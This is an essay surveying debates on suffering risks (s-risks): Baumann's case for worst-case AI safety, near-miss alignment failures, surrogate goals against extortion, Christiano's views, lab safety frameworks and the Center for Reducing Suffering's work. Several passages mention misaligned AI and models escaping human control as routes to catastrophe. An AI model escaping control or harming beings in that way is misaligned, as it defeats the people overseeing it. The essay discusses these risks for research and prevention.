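The formula also qualifies the claim that the two kinds of work complement each other. In the first case, a fail-safe measure that cuts the risk from misaligned AI by a fifth lowers the total by 0.4 points, while a surrogate goal that cuts the risk from aligned AI by a fifth lowers it by 0.12 points. If the chance of alignment rises to 90%, the fail-safe measure lowers the total by 0.1 points and the surrogate goal by 0.18. Progress in alignment thus makes fail-safe measures less valuable and precautions inside aligned AI more valuable. An AI can have all of these features, but a person deciding what to work on still has to guess how likely alignment is to succeed.

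### General methods and particular goals

A commenter under Baumann's post objected to the phrase "striking coincidence". The commenter wrote that Google uses the same algorithms to find web pages about the Comic Sans typeface and to answer questions about private investigators, which might seem just as striking. A method for sorting numbers can likewise sort words. If alignment research produces a general way to make an AI pursue a chosen goal, people can choose the goal of avoiding suffering.

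Baumann conceded that alignment is general-purpose in this sense. If people aligned an AI with the goal of reducing s-risks, he wrote, alignment and worst-case safety would be the same thing, with some caveats. But he argued that in practice people will choose "human values" or an economic goal. He acknowledged that the problem might then no longer be technical.

This is a larger concession than it may seem, because Baumann had defined worst-case AI safety as technical work. If the methods already exist and people choose other goals for them, the remaining task is persuasion or policy. But some technical work would be left. According to Paul Christiano, adversarial training, which searches for situations where a system fails, needs some information about what counts as a catastrophic failure. A team that uses it to prevent accidents will not automatically look for s-risks. Someone has to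 specify them, which is hard when the victims might be unfamiliar kinds of minds. An AI with the goal of avoiding suffering also needs a way to respond to threats that exploit that goal.

### Near misses

Gloor partly sided with the commenter. He agreed that the coincidence was not obvious, and that if most of the expected harm came from misaligned AI, people who want to reduce s-risks should work on the top priorities in alignment. However, he thought that most of the harm arguably came from near misses, which would not occur if nobody tried to align AI. He worried less that alignment would never get started than that it would work well in some respects while the overall result went wrong. He therefore found it very unlikely that alignment work and effective s-risk work overlap completely.

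Near misses happen in ordinary life too. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Charles Delavan, who worked in computer support for Hillary Clinton's team, was asked about a suspicious email sent to the campaign's chairman and called it "a legitimate email". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". The email came from hackers, and the mistake helped them get into the chairman's account. Either a correct answer or gibberish would have kept them out.

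Adding near misses to the formula as a third state shows how they could affect the total. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that the probability of an s-risk is 1% with an aligned AI, 20% after a near miss and 5% with a completely misaligned AI.

| Progress in alignment | Aligned | Near miss | Completely misaligned | Total s-risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 10% | 5% | 85% | 5.35% |
| Partial | 40% | 20% | 40% | 6.4% |
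| Advanced | 80% | 10% | 10% | 3.3% |

Partial progress on alignment increases the risk here, and further progress reduces it. With these figures, shifting probability away from complete misalignment reduces the risk only if less than about 21% of the shifted probability goes to near misses. Between the first two rows, a third of it does, so the risk rises. The table counts every s-risk as equally bad. If near misses led to worse suffering than other s-risks, the limit would be lower.

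Baumann was not convinced that near misses dominate. He replied that completely misaligned AI is also dangerous, since it might create suffering as a side effect or come into conflict with aligned AIs. Some imperfect designs might cause far more suffering than either a fully aligned or a fully misaligned AI, but others might be more benign. He also pointed out that alignment research is already under way, so even if the first efforts made near misses more likely, additional ones might make them less likely. Nobody knows which row of the table describes the world, so the possibility of near misses is a stronger reason to choose alignment projects carefully than to oppose the field.

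Yudkowsky's principle for making that choice was that designers should keep an AI's design far from any that poses a "hyperexistential risk", meaning one whose effects would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. This is impossible for ordinary existential risks, because any AI powerful enough to save the world could destroy it with a few changes. Fates worse than death are more specific outcomes. To produce them, an AI would usually need to identify what people dread most, and designers can try not to give it that information. The same principle underlies the advice never to give an AI a complete representation of human values.

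Designers could withhold that information by building an AI that avoids affecting the world except in ways its operators have approved. If people train an AI on labelled examples, they can label both death and worse fates "bad", so that the labels do not teach it to tell them apart. Developers have not withheld this information from today's language models, which learn from vast quantities of human writing that describes in detail what people fear. However, the danger that Yudkowsky describes arises mainly when what people fear is built into an AI's goal, rather than when the AI has only learned about it.

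Yudkowsky presents this as a principle of alignment, not as an alternative to it. In the middle row of the table, a measure that halved the risk from near misses would lower the total by two points, and alignment researchers alone could produce such a measure. This supports Baumann's claim that some projects do much more than others to reduce s-risks, but not the idea that those projects belong to a separate field.

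### Gloor on downside-focused values

Gloor weighed these considerations at greater length in an essay on "downside-focused" values, which in practice mean giving priority to making bad outcomes less likely. He concluded that alignment is probably good by these standards, though the possible results vary widely.

On the positive side, an aligned AI with some compassion would accept small losses to avoid creating the suffering workers and simulated minds that Gloor described in 2016. It might run fewer or less detailed simulations, or use slightly less efficient workers that are happy most of the time.

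On the negative side, alignment research makes what Gloor called "aligned-ish AI" more likely, and the outcomes of such AI could be very good or very bad. He thought that most flawed attempts would probably lead to no more suffering than an ordinary misaligned AI, but that a few could be exceptionally bad. An AI with human values might also meet a rival that threatened it with whatever humans fear. And because humans value conscious life, an aligned AI might fill the future with minds whose suffering nobody noticed, such as animals in nature simulations that people made for their beauty.

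Gloor judged alignment work "roughly neutral or slightly positive" if researchers paid little attention to the worst outcomes, and strongly positive if they took great care to avoid them. He favoured AI that lets people correct it, since this gives them more time to find mistakes. He also suggested first building a limited AI that could prevent arms races without representing human values in full. He expected considerable overlap between the methods most likely to succeed and those least likely to fail terribly, as long as researchers did not feel pressed for time.

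The essay challenges Baumann only mildly, as he had also allowed that an aligned AI may be safer overall. But it weakens the "striking coincidence" argument, because caution and the ability to correct mistakes serve both goals. Developers in a hurry may skip precautions that mainly guard against unlikely disasters, which would shrink the overlap.

### Christiano on tractability

Christiano, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, questioned the claim that s-risks are easier to work on than alignment. In an interview, *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), he put the two problems "in the same ballpark" and thought s-risks might be less tractable. He said that alignment researchers have an unusually clear idea of what could go wrong, whereas the routes to s-risks are "fuzzy".

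Baumann and Christiano disagreed about what makes a problem easy. Baumann emphasised that preventing particular bad outcomes is a less ambitious goal than alignment, while Christiano emphasised that it is hard to know what to do about a danger nobody can describe precisely. Both could be right, but Christiano's objection applies less to precise proposals such as surrogate goals. He said surrogate goals had at first seemed crazy to him but he had become "significantly more enthusiastic" about them, though he was unsure whether they would work. He expected more from common-sense steps, such as avoiding situations in which people threaten each other. Many of these steps are political and would fall outside Baumann's definition.

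Christiano also gave s-risks less weight for reasons unrelated to tractability. He thought they were most likely to arise from threats that someone carried out, and he put the chance of significant harm from such threats at around 1%. Because people are far more likely to aim for good outcomes than for bad ones, he expected the good to outweigh the bad unless the worst outcomes are much worse than the best are good.

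He discussed that question by imagining a gamble that yields the best possible future with probability p and the worst otherwise, and asking how high p must be for the gamble to be better than an empty universe. An answer of 50% means that the worst future is as bad as the best is good. An answer of 99% means that it is 99 times as bad as the best is good, since a 99% chance of the best must balance a 1% chance of the worst. Christiano placed most of his confidence between these figures, with a third to a half of it at or very near 50%. He also gave some weight to views on which the worst future is so bad that preventing it outweighs everything else. This was why he thought s-risks deserved some attention even though they were not his priority.

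The interview also came up in the 2020 question-and-answer thread, after someone asked for the most likely reason that s-risks would not be worth working on. One commenter summarised Christiano as saying that s-risks seem less tractable than alignment, which slightly overstates what he said. Baumann answered that, apart from disagreements about values, the most likely reason was that s-risks might prove too unlikely or too far in the future for anyone to influence now. He did not believe either at the time but said he might change his mind. He also said in the thread that he had begun to doubt whether it helps to contrast s-risks with existential risks at all.

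### The forecast about incentives

Baumann's prediction about neglectedness is the easiest part of his case to check. He expected economic forces to push towards alignment, because a powerful AI is of little use if it does not reliably do what its owner wants. He saw no similar incentive for precautions against s-risks and doubted that such precautions would ever become mainstream.

The safety policies of major developers broadly fit this. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI monitors dangers ranging from help with biological weapons to models that escape human control. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside review, notes that the new version gives a prominent place to misaligned models used inside the company, whereas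 the old one had a single sentence on alignment. The framework therefore gives alignment more attention than before, but suffering is not among its three areas.

OpenAI's criteria for choosing these areas make it unlikely that s-risks will be added soon. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* explains that a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. An s-risk would clearly be severe and might well be irreversible, but measuring it is much harder because there is no agreed test for whether an AI system can suffer.

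Anthropic (2026) describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as a voluntary framework for reducing catastrophic risks. The company says it does not intend the document to be comprehensive and wants to keep it focused on "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most". Such policies are thus better evidence of a company's priorities than of everything it does. They may also reduce s-risks indirectly, since an AI that escapes human control is one possible cause of them.

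It is less clear that economic forces explain the pattern. OpenAI (2026) still treats its 2025 framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, but has added a second document to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, so legal pressure may matter as well as profit. AI Lab Watch calls the 2025 framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks". Customers reward a system that works well every day, and a failure once in a million uses may hardly affect sales. If companies neglect rare failures of alignment too, the gap between the two fields is smaller than Baumann predicted.

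Outside the companies, s-risks have a place on the influential problem list of 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to do good with their careers. The list puts them under "emerging priorities", alongside the moral status of digital minds. They rank below loss of control, the problem alignment researchers work on, which is one of the list's core problems.

Baumann's forecast is least convincing for measures against threats. A company that sells AI agents to negotiate for its customers has a commercial reason to protect those agents from extortion. It might pay for research on surrogate goals even if it had no interest in preventing simulated minds from suffering.

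## The Center for Reducing Suffering and Avoiding the Worst, 2020 to 2026

By September 2020 Baumann had founded the Center for Reducing Suffering with Magnus Vinding and written about electoral reform, the governance of outer space and ways to represent future generations in politics. He and Vinding largely agreed on what the center should try to achieve. Vinding's book *Suffering-Focused Ethics* came out in May of that year.

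### A wider remit

The center aims to reduce suffering no matter who experiences it or when, so its concern extends to wild animals and possibly to invertebrates and artificial beings. According to its *Strategic plan*, its research covers suffering-focused ethics, s-risks and what to work on first. The founders did not mind whether they or others did the research. They wanted to start a project that would spread across many academic disciplines and leave people in the future better able to reduce suffering, which they call capacity building.

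In the plan they remain agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to reshape society, because nobody knows whether, when or in what form it will arrive. They also cite psychological research suggesting that people settle too early on a single focus. This is a change from Baumann's 2018 post, which assumed that advanced AI would transform the long-term future.

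Baumann answered questions about the new center in the September 2020 thread on the Effective Altruism Forum. When asked what success would look like after ten years, he said he hoped that many more people would care about s-risks and that research on them would become established in universities or other social movements. A commenter pointed out that all this could happen without the center. Baumann acknowledged that he and his colleagues had no procedure for measuring their impact.

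Another participant thought that moral disagreement explained most of the difference between people who prioritise s-risks and those who prioritise existential risks, or x-risks. Baumann replied using two terms from David Althaus's rough calculation, the N-ratio, which is the moral weight of suffering relative to happiness, and the E-ratio, which is the expected amount of happiness per unit of suffering. He guessed that moral disagreement matters more, because people's factual beliefs are closer together. Many who share his priorities accept some reasons for optimism, but not the claim that happiness will exceed suffering by a million to one.

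Baumann's own N-ratio is high. In an online poll, he and Vinding answered that no amount of happiness could make up for a day of drowning in lava. Baumann explained that he was describing a trade-off for himself, and that he probably would have answered differently about a single minute.

He also called "x-risk vs s-risk" perhaps "a false dichotomy", because there are many more ways to improve the long-term future than the contrast suggests. He wanted to find steps that look good across many scenarios. He thought a plausible good outcome would be a society with some moral concern for all sentient beings and stable ways of reaching compromises. Cultivated meat is an example of such a compromise, since it could spare animals without requiring anyone to give up meat.

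### The book's case for focusing on s-risks

*Avoiding the Worst* appeared in October 2022, with a free PDF edition. Baumann explained in *New book on s-risks* that he wrote it because no comprehensive introduction to s-risks existed, and that he wrote mainly for effective altruists who already care about the long-term future. Its three parts cover what s-risks are, whether to focus on them and how to reduce them. None of the eleven chapters is devoted to AI.

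According to Mat Rozas's *Review of the book* (2023), the first part of *Avoiding the Worst* classifies s-risks as incidental, agential or natural. Baumann also distinguishes dangers that people can already imagine from those they can't, just as nobody in ancient Greece could have foreseen nuclear war. He sets aside suffering in unreachable parts of the universe, since nobody can do anything about it. In *Tobias Baumann on Artificial Sentience and Reducing the Risk of Astronomical Suffering*, a Future of Life Institute interview that the center announced in March 2023, he said that most s-risks are probably ones nobody has thought of. If so, the measures he listed in 2017 can cover only part of the problem, since a tripwire, for example, has to test for a particular kind of behaviour.

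The second part defends the focus on s-risks. In an earlier essay, Baumann (2020) divided the case for this focus into three premises: that the long-term future matters most, that severe suffering deserves priority, and that preventing the worst outcomes is the most effective way to reduce suffering. To explain the last premise, he compared a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as today, and a future in which an s-risk comes about. Someone who focuses on the worst cases thinks the difference between the second and third futures is so much larger than the difference between the first and second that it outweighs the lower probability of an s-risk.

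According to Rozas, Baumann puts the probability of an s-risk at no less than one in a thousand. As an illustration, if we count the suffering in a future like the present as 1 and assume that an s-risk would involve a million times as much, the s-risk adds at least 1,000 to the expected total. The present level would add only 1, even if it were certain to continue. Reducing today's level by 1% would lower the expected total by 0.01, as would lowering the probability of the s-risk by one in a hundred million.

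This calculation makes the case look overwhelming, but no one could tell whether a project had changed a probability by one in a hundred million, or in which direction.

Baumann himself raised a related difficulty: if the future is a million times larger than the present, perhaps a million times as many people will shape it, and each person alive today may have only a millionth of the influence. The larger stakes and the smaller influence would then cancel out. He replied that people today are in an unusual position because they can influence their successors without being influenced in return. That advantage lasts only if later generations don't undo what earlier ones did, and he thought that in most cases they probably would undo it.

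*Is most expected suffering due to worst case scenarios* (2021), an analysis on Baumann's website, raises the possibility that the worst futures contain so much suffering because it is hard to prevent in them. If so, people should work on less extreme futures, even if most expected suffering lies in the extreme ones.

Baumann devoted a chapter to cognitive biases that might lead people to dismiss s-risks. In the interview he mentioned wishful thinking and finding it more satisfying to help ten beings out of ten than eleven out of a thousand. But he acknowledged that people might also be drawn to s-risks because science-fiction scenarios are exciting. In the 2020 essay he added that people may overestimate their control over the distant future. Because there are biases on both sides, they are a better reason for caution than for taking up the cause.

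He ended that essay by endorsing moderate versions of all three premises and rejecting the strong versions. Work on s-risks seemed valuable to him, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work".

### Risk factors, moral advocacy and politics

Baumann can't foresee most s-risks, so he looks for risk factors, which are conditions that make many different s-risks more likely or more severe. Doctors similarly treat high blood pressure because it contributes to several diseases, without needing to know which one a patient would get. Risk factors include political polarisation and a lack of concern for beings that have no political power. People who find worst-case scenarios too depressing to think about can work on these conditions instead.

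The book gives particular attention to one remedy, moral advocacy. In *How can we reduce s-risks?*, Baumann (2021) argues that the values of future decision-makers are probably the most fundamental influence on how the future will go. He therefore favours expanding the moral circle, which means getting people to take seriously the interests of more kinds of beings, including animals and any artificial minds that can suffer. This is more urgent if society's values will soon become fixed. If they won't, advocates could learn more first and leave some of the work to their successors.

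Baumann also warns that moral advocacy could backfire. A controversial campaign might provoke a lasting backlash, and a severe conflict involving an altruistic movement could lead to an s-risk. He told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, that the largest such danger was that these ideas might become part of a culture war. Rozas finds the worry about backfiring "controversial", because the harmful scenarios seem much less plausible than the beneficial ones. That may be true, but under the expected-value reasoning Baumann uses to argue that s-risks are important, an unlikely harm can outweigh a likely benefit if it is bad enough. This makes it hard to be confident about any remedy.

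Polarisation makes fair compromise harder and tends to worsen conflicts, so Baumann also suggests voting reform, public service broadcasting, citizens' assemblies and compulsory voting. Rozas adds that the book considers a gradual move from presidential to parliamentary systems. With Althaus, Baumann had also studied how to keep people with psychopathic, narcissistic, manipulative or sadistic traits out of power, since such a leader might establish a permanent global dictatorship.

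He also wants laws against threats and extortion to keep working in unfamiliar circumstances, such as conflicts between advanced AI systems. Legal researchers could study how to apply these laws to nations, multinational companies and new kinds of actors. Baumann's 2018 post had left the problem of extortion to the designers of AI systems.

Most of these measures would be worthwhile even if s-risks turned out to be negligible, which helps to build support. However, many people already work on voting reform and polarisation for reasons unrelated to s-risks. In 2018 Baumann argued for worst-case AI safety partly on the ground that hardly anyone worked on it or would later. That argument is much weaker for improving politics, so he would need another reason to think a few more people could make a large difference.

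### AI as one lever among several

Baumann does not think anyone can realistically stop technological progress. According to Rozas, Baumann argues in the book's chapter on emerging technologies that moral concern must not fall behind technology, and that new technologies must not destabilise politics. Instability could start arms races or put dangerous tools in the hands of cruel people. Rozas concludes that AI safety appears to be one of the best ways to address the problem.

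Baumann's own wording in 2021 was more cautious. He wrote that transformative AI "may or may not be an exceptionally important lever", and that worst-case AI safety could be a priority to the extent that AI is such a lever. He thought ways of preventing conflicts between AI systems were particularly promising, and that some of the most useful policies, such as improving relations between countries, might have little to do with AI directly.

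His technical priorities had changed too. In the 2021 overview, he singles out surrogate goals as a particularly promising idea but does not mention tripwires, backup goals or networks that detect suffering. This is close to the position Gloor took in 2018.

The main reason Baumann gives for the wider approach is that people can foresee so little of the future. He therefore wants to prepare society for whatever comes, and he describes capacity building as perhaps the most important task. He told the Future of Life Institute that this was why he rejected the defeatist view that nobody can do anything about s-risks yet.

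He also argued that some people in the past, such as early advocates of democracy and the rule of law, had made a lasting and fairly predictable difference. These examples are weaker evidence than he suggests, because people remember reformers whose ideas turned out well. A fair test would include those who were just as confident and did harm.

The interviewer pointed out that nobody working on the distant future sees the results, and asked whether it might be better to work on short-term problems and learn from them. Baumann agreed that the lack of feedback was a major problem but doubted that short-term work would solve it. Campaigners for an animal welfare law find out whether they can get it passed, but they learn little from that about how to reduce suffering in the long run.

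### Rozas's objections

Rozas calls the book "groundbreaking" and agrees with most of it, but objects to how Baumann defines s-risks. He thinks excluding industrial animal farming makes the definition too restrictive, and he would count any possible future with substantial suffering as an s-risk.

Baumann had partly conceded the point in the 2020 thread. He said that s-risks can differ in severity by many orders of magnitude, which a definition with a single threshold tends to hide. He knew of no clear solution but thought it might help to just speak of reducing future suffering. The word "substantial" in Rozas's alternative is just as vague as "astronomical" and would apply to much of the present world.

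Rozas also objects to counting total suffering. If a civilisation filled the universe with wonderful lives, but everyone had a very mild unpleasant sensation for a few minutes, the total suffering would be astronomical with enough people. The definition would then classify this near-paradise as a serious s-risk. One could instead measure average well-being or count the lives in which the bad outweighs the good, but Rozas acknowledges that these measures also have unwelcome implications.

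Baumann's defenders have a fairly good answer, because the Center for Reducing Suffering usually describes s-risks in terms of severe or intense suffering. Its *How can we best reduce suffering?* refers to "significant levels of intense suffering on an astronomical scale". Mild discomfort does not count under that description, however many people feel it. But the description requires a second threshold, for intensity, and someone has to decide where to set it.

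The most important objection to the expected-value case concerns fanaticism. If people multiply probabilities by stakes, any outcome that is bad enough should dominate their decisions, however unlikely it is. Rozas writes that Baumann endorses this view and overlooks the problem throughout the book. Baumann's other work does address it. In the 2020 essay he warned of a "fine line" between taking expected values seriously and Pascalian reasoning, named after the philosopher Blaise Pascal, who argued that even a small chance of eternal reward justifies belief in God. In the interview Baumann said that people should treat speculative ideas with some caution and not abandon work on present suffering.

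*Non-Negligible*, a February 2026 essay from the Center for Reducing Suffering, gives a fuller reply. It accepts that people may reasonably ignore extremely small probabilities, but argues that the probability of an s-risk is not that small. It makes the familiar point that s-risks could arise in many ways, and adds that cruelty, indifference and natural processes have already caused mass suffering. It also cites new technology and the possible size of future populations, though a larger population would mainly make a catastrophe worse rather than more likely.

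A one-in-a-thousand chance that an s-risk happens is not negligible, since people buy insurance against less likely events. But someone choosing a career or making a donation needs to know the chance of preventing one. If a project had a one-in-a-million chance of averting an s-risk that would otherwise occur, its overall chance of success would be one in a billion. The worry about fanaticism would then apply in full. Rozas suggests that people who share this worry could work on s-risks that are more probable and less severe.

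### Artificial sentience and the pace of AI

Many of the worst scenarios involve artificial minds, so it matters whether such minds will exist. Baumann told the Future of Life Institute that artificial sentience is probably possible in principle, but that people may never build it, just as they may never build underwater cities. Pain and pleasure evolved in animals because they help with learning, whereas a language model learns to predict the next word. He acknowledged that this difference does not prove that language models can't be sentient.

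He was fairly sure that the models of the time were not sentient. Asked about the next 20 or 30 years, he said sentient AI was "rather unlikely" in the foreseeable future if progress was "not too rapid" and continued at its existing pace. He worried that false alarms could lead AI researchers to dismiss the subject as crazy, so that nobody would listen if a system did suffer. He favoured taking precautions as long as nobody knows whether AI systems are sentient.

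That condition may not hold. The Center for Reducing Suffering's April 2026 essay *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* begins the strongest case for focusing on AI with the claim that AI could have "imminent world-shaping potential".

Rapid progress would not by itself make sentient AI likely, because a more capable AI is not necessarily sentient. Baumann's estimate applied only to moderate progress, and he gave none for rapid progress. Rapid progress would, however, weaken one reason for the center's wide remit, which was that transformative AI might be far off or never arrive.

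### The center's turn to AI and space governance

In 2026 the center gave AI more attention, publishing posts on AI welfare, the neglect of animals in AI policy, and whether people who want to reduce suffering should focus on AI at all. In July it proposed a field called suffering-focused AI governance, which would study how laws, institutions and norms for AI could reduce suffering.

Researchers in this field would examine policies that others support for reasons such as national security or protection against biological weapons. They would ask whether each policy also reduces suffering and, if not, how to improve it. Many of the measures the center has in mind, such as better monitoring of AI systems and international cooperation, are already common proposals. The new field will therefore add the most where concern for suffering would change a policy. This is most likely for rules about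 animals and possible artificial minds, since most existing policies aim to protect humans.

The center's other main subject is expansion into space. In a second interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Tobias Baumann on Space Colonization and Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, Baumann said that a civilisation spread across many stars could be a million or a billion times larger than today's, so even familiar kinds of suffering would become astronomical in scale. He was "fairly skeptical" that large-scale colonisation would happen, because Mars is a barren wasteland, Earth is far from running out of room, and a bunker in Antarctica would probably offer a better refuge from nuclear war. He still saw a case for focusing on colonisation, because the stakes might outweigh the low probability. The center's work on space depends heavily on this expected-value reasoning, which Rozas questioned.

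By December 2026 the Center for Reducing Suffering had published a list of open research questions on AI and space and announced an essay contest on space expansion. It remained small, with the equivalent of about three full-time staff. It had reported a year earlier, in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), that all its money came from individual donors. It was trying to raise $100,000 by March 2027 to hire one or two researchers to develop policies on AI or space that would reduce s-risks. A working group called the S-risk and AI Governance Exchange was due to start in January.
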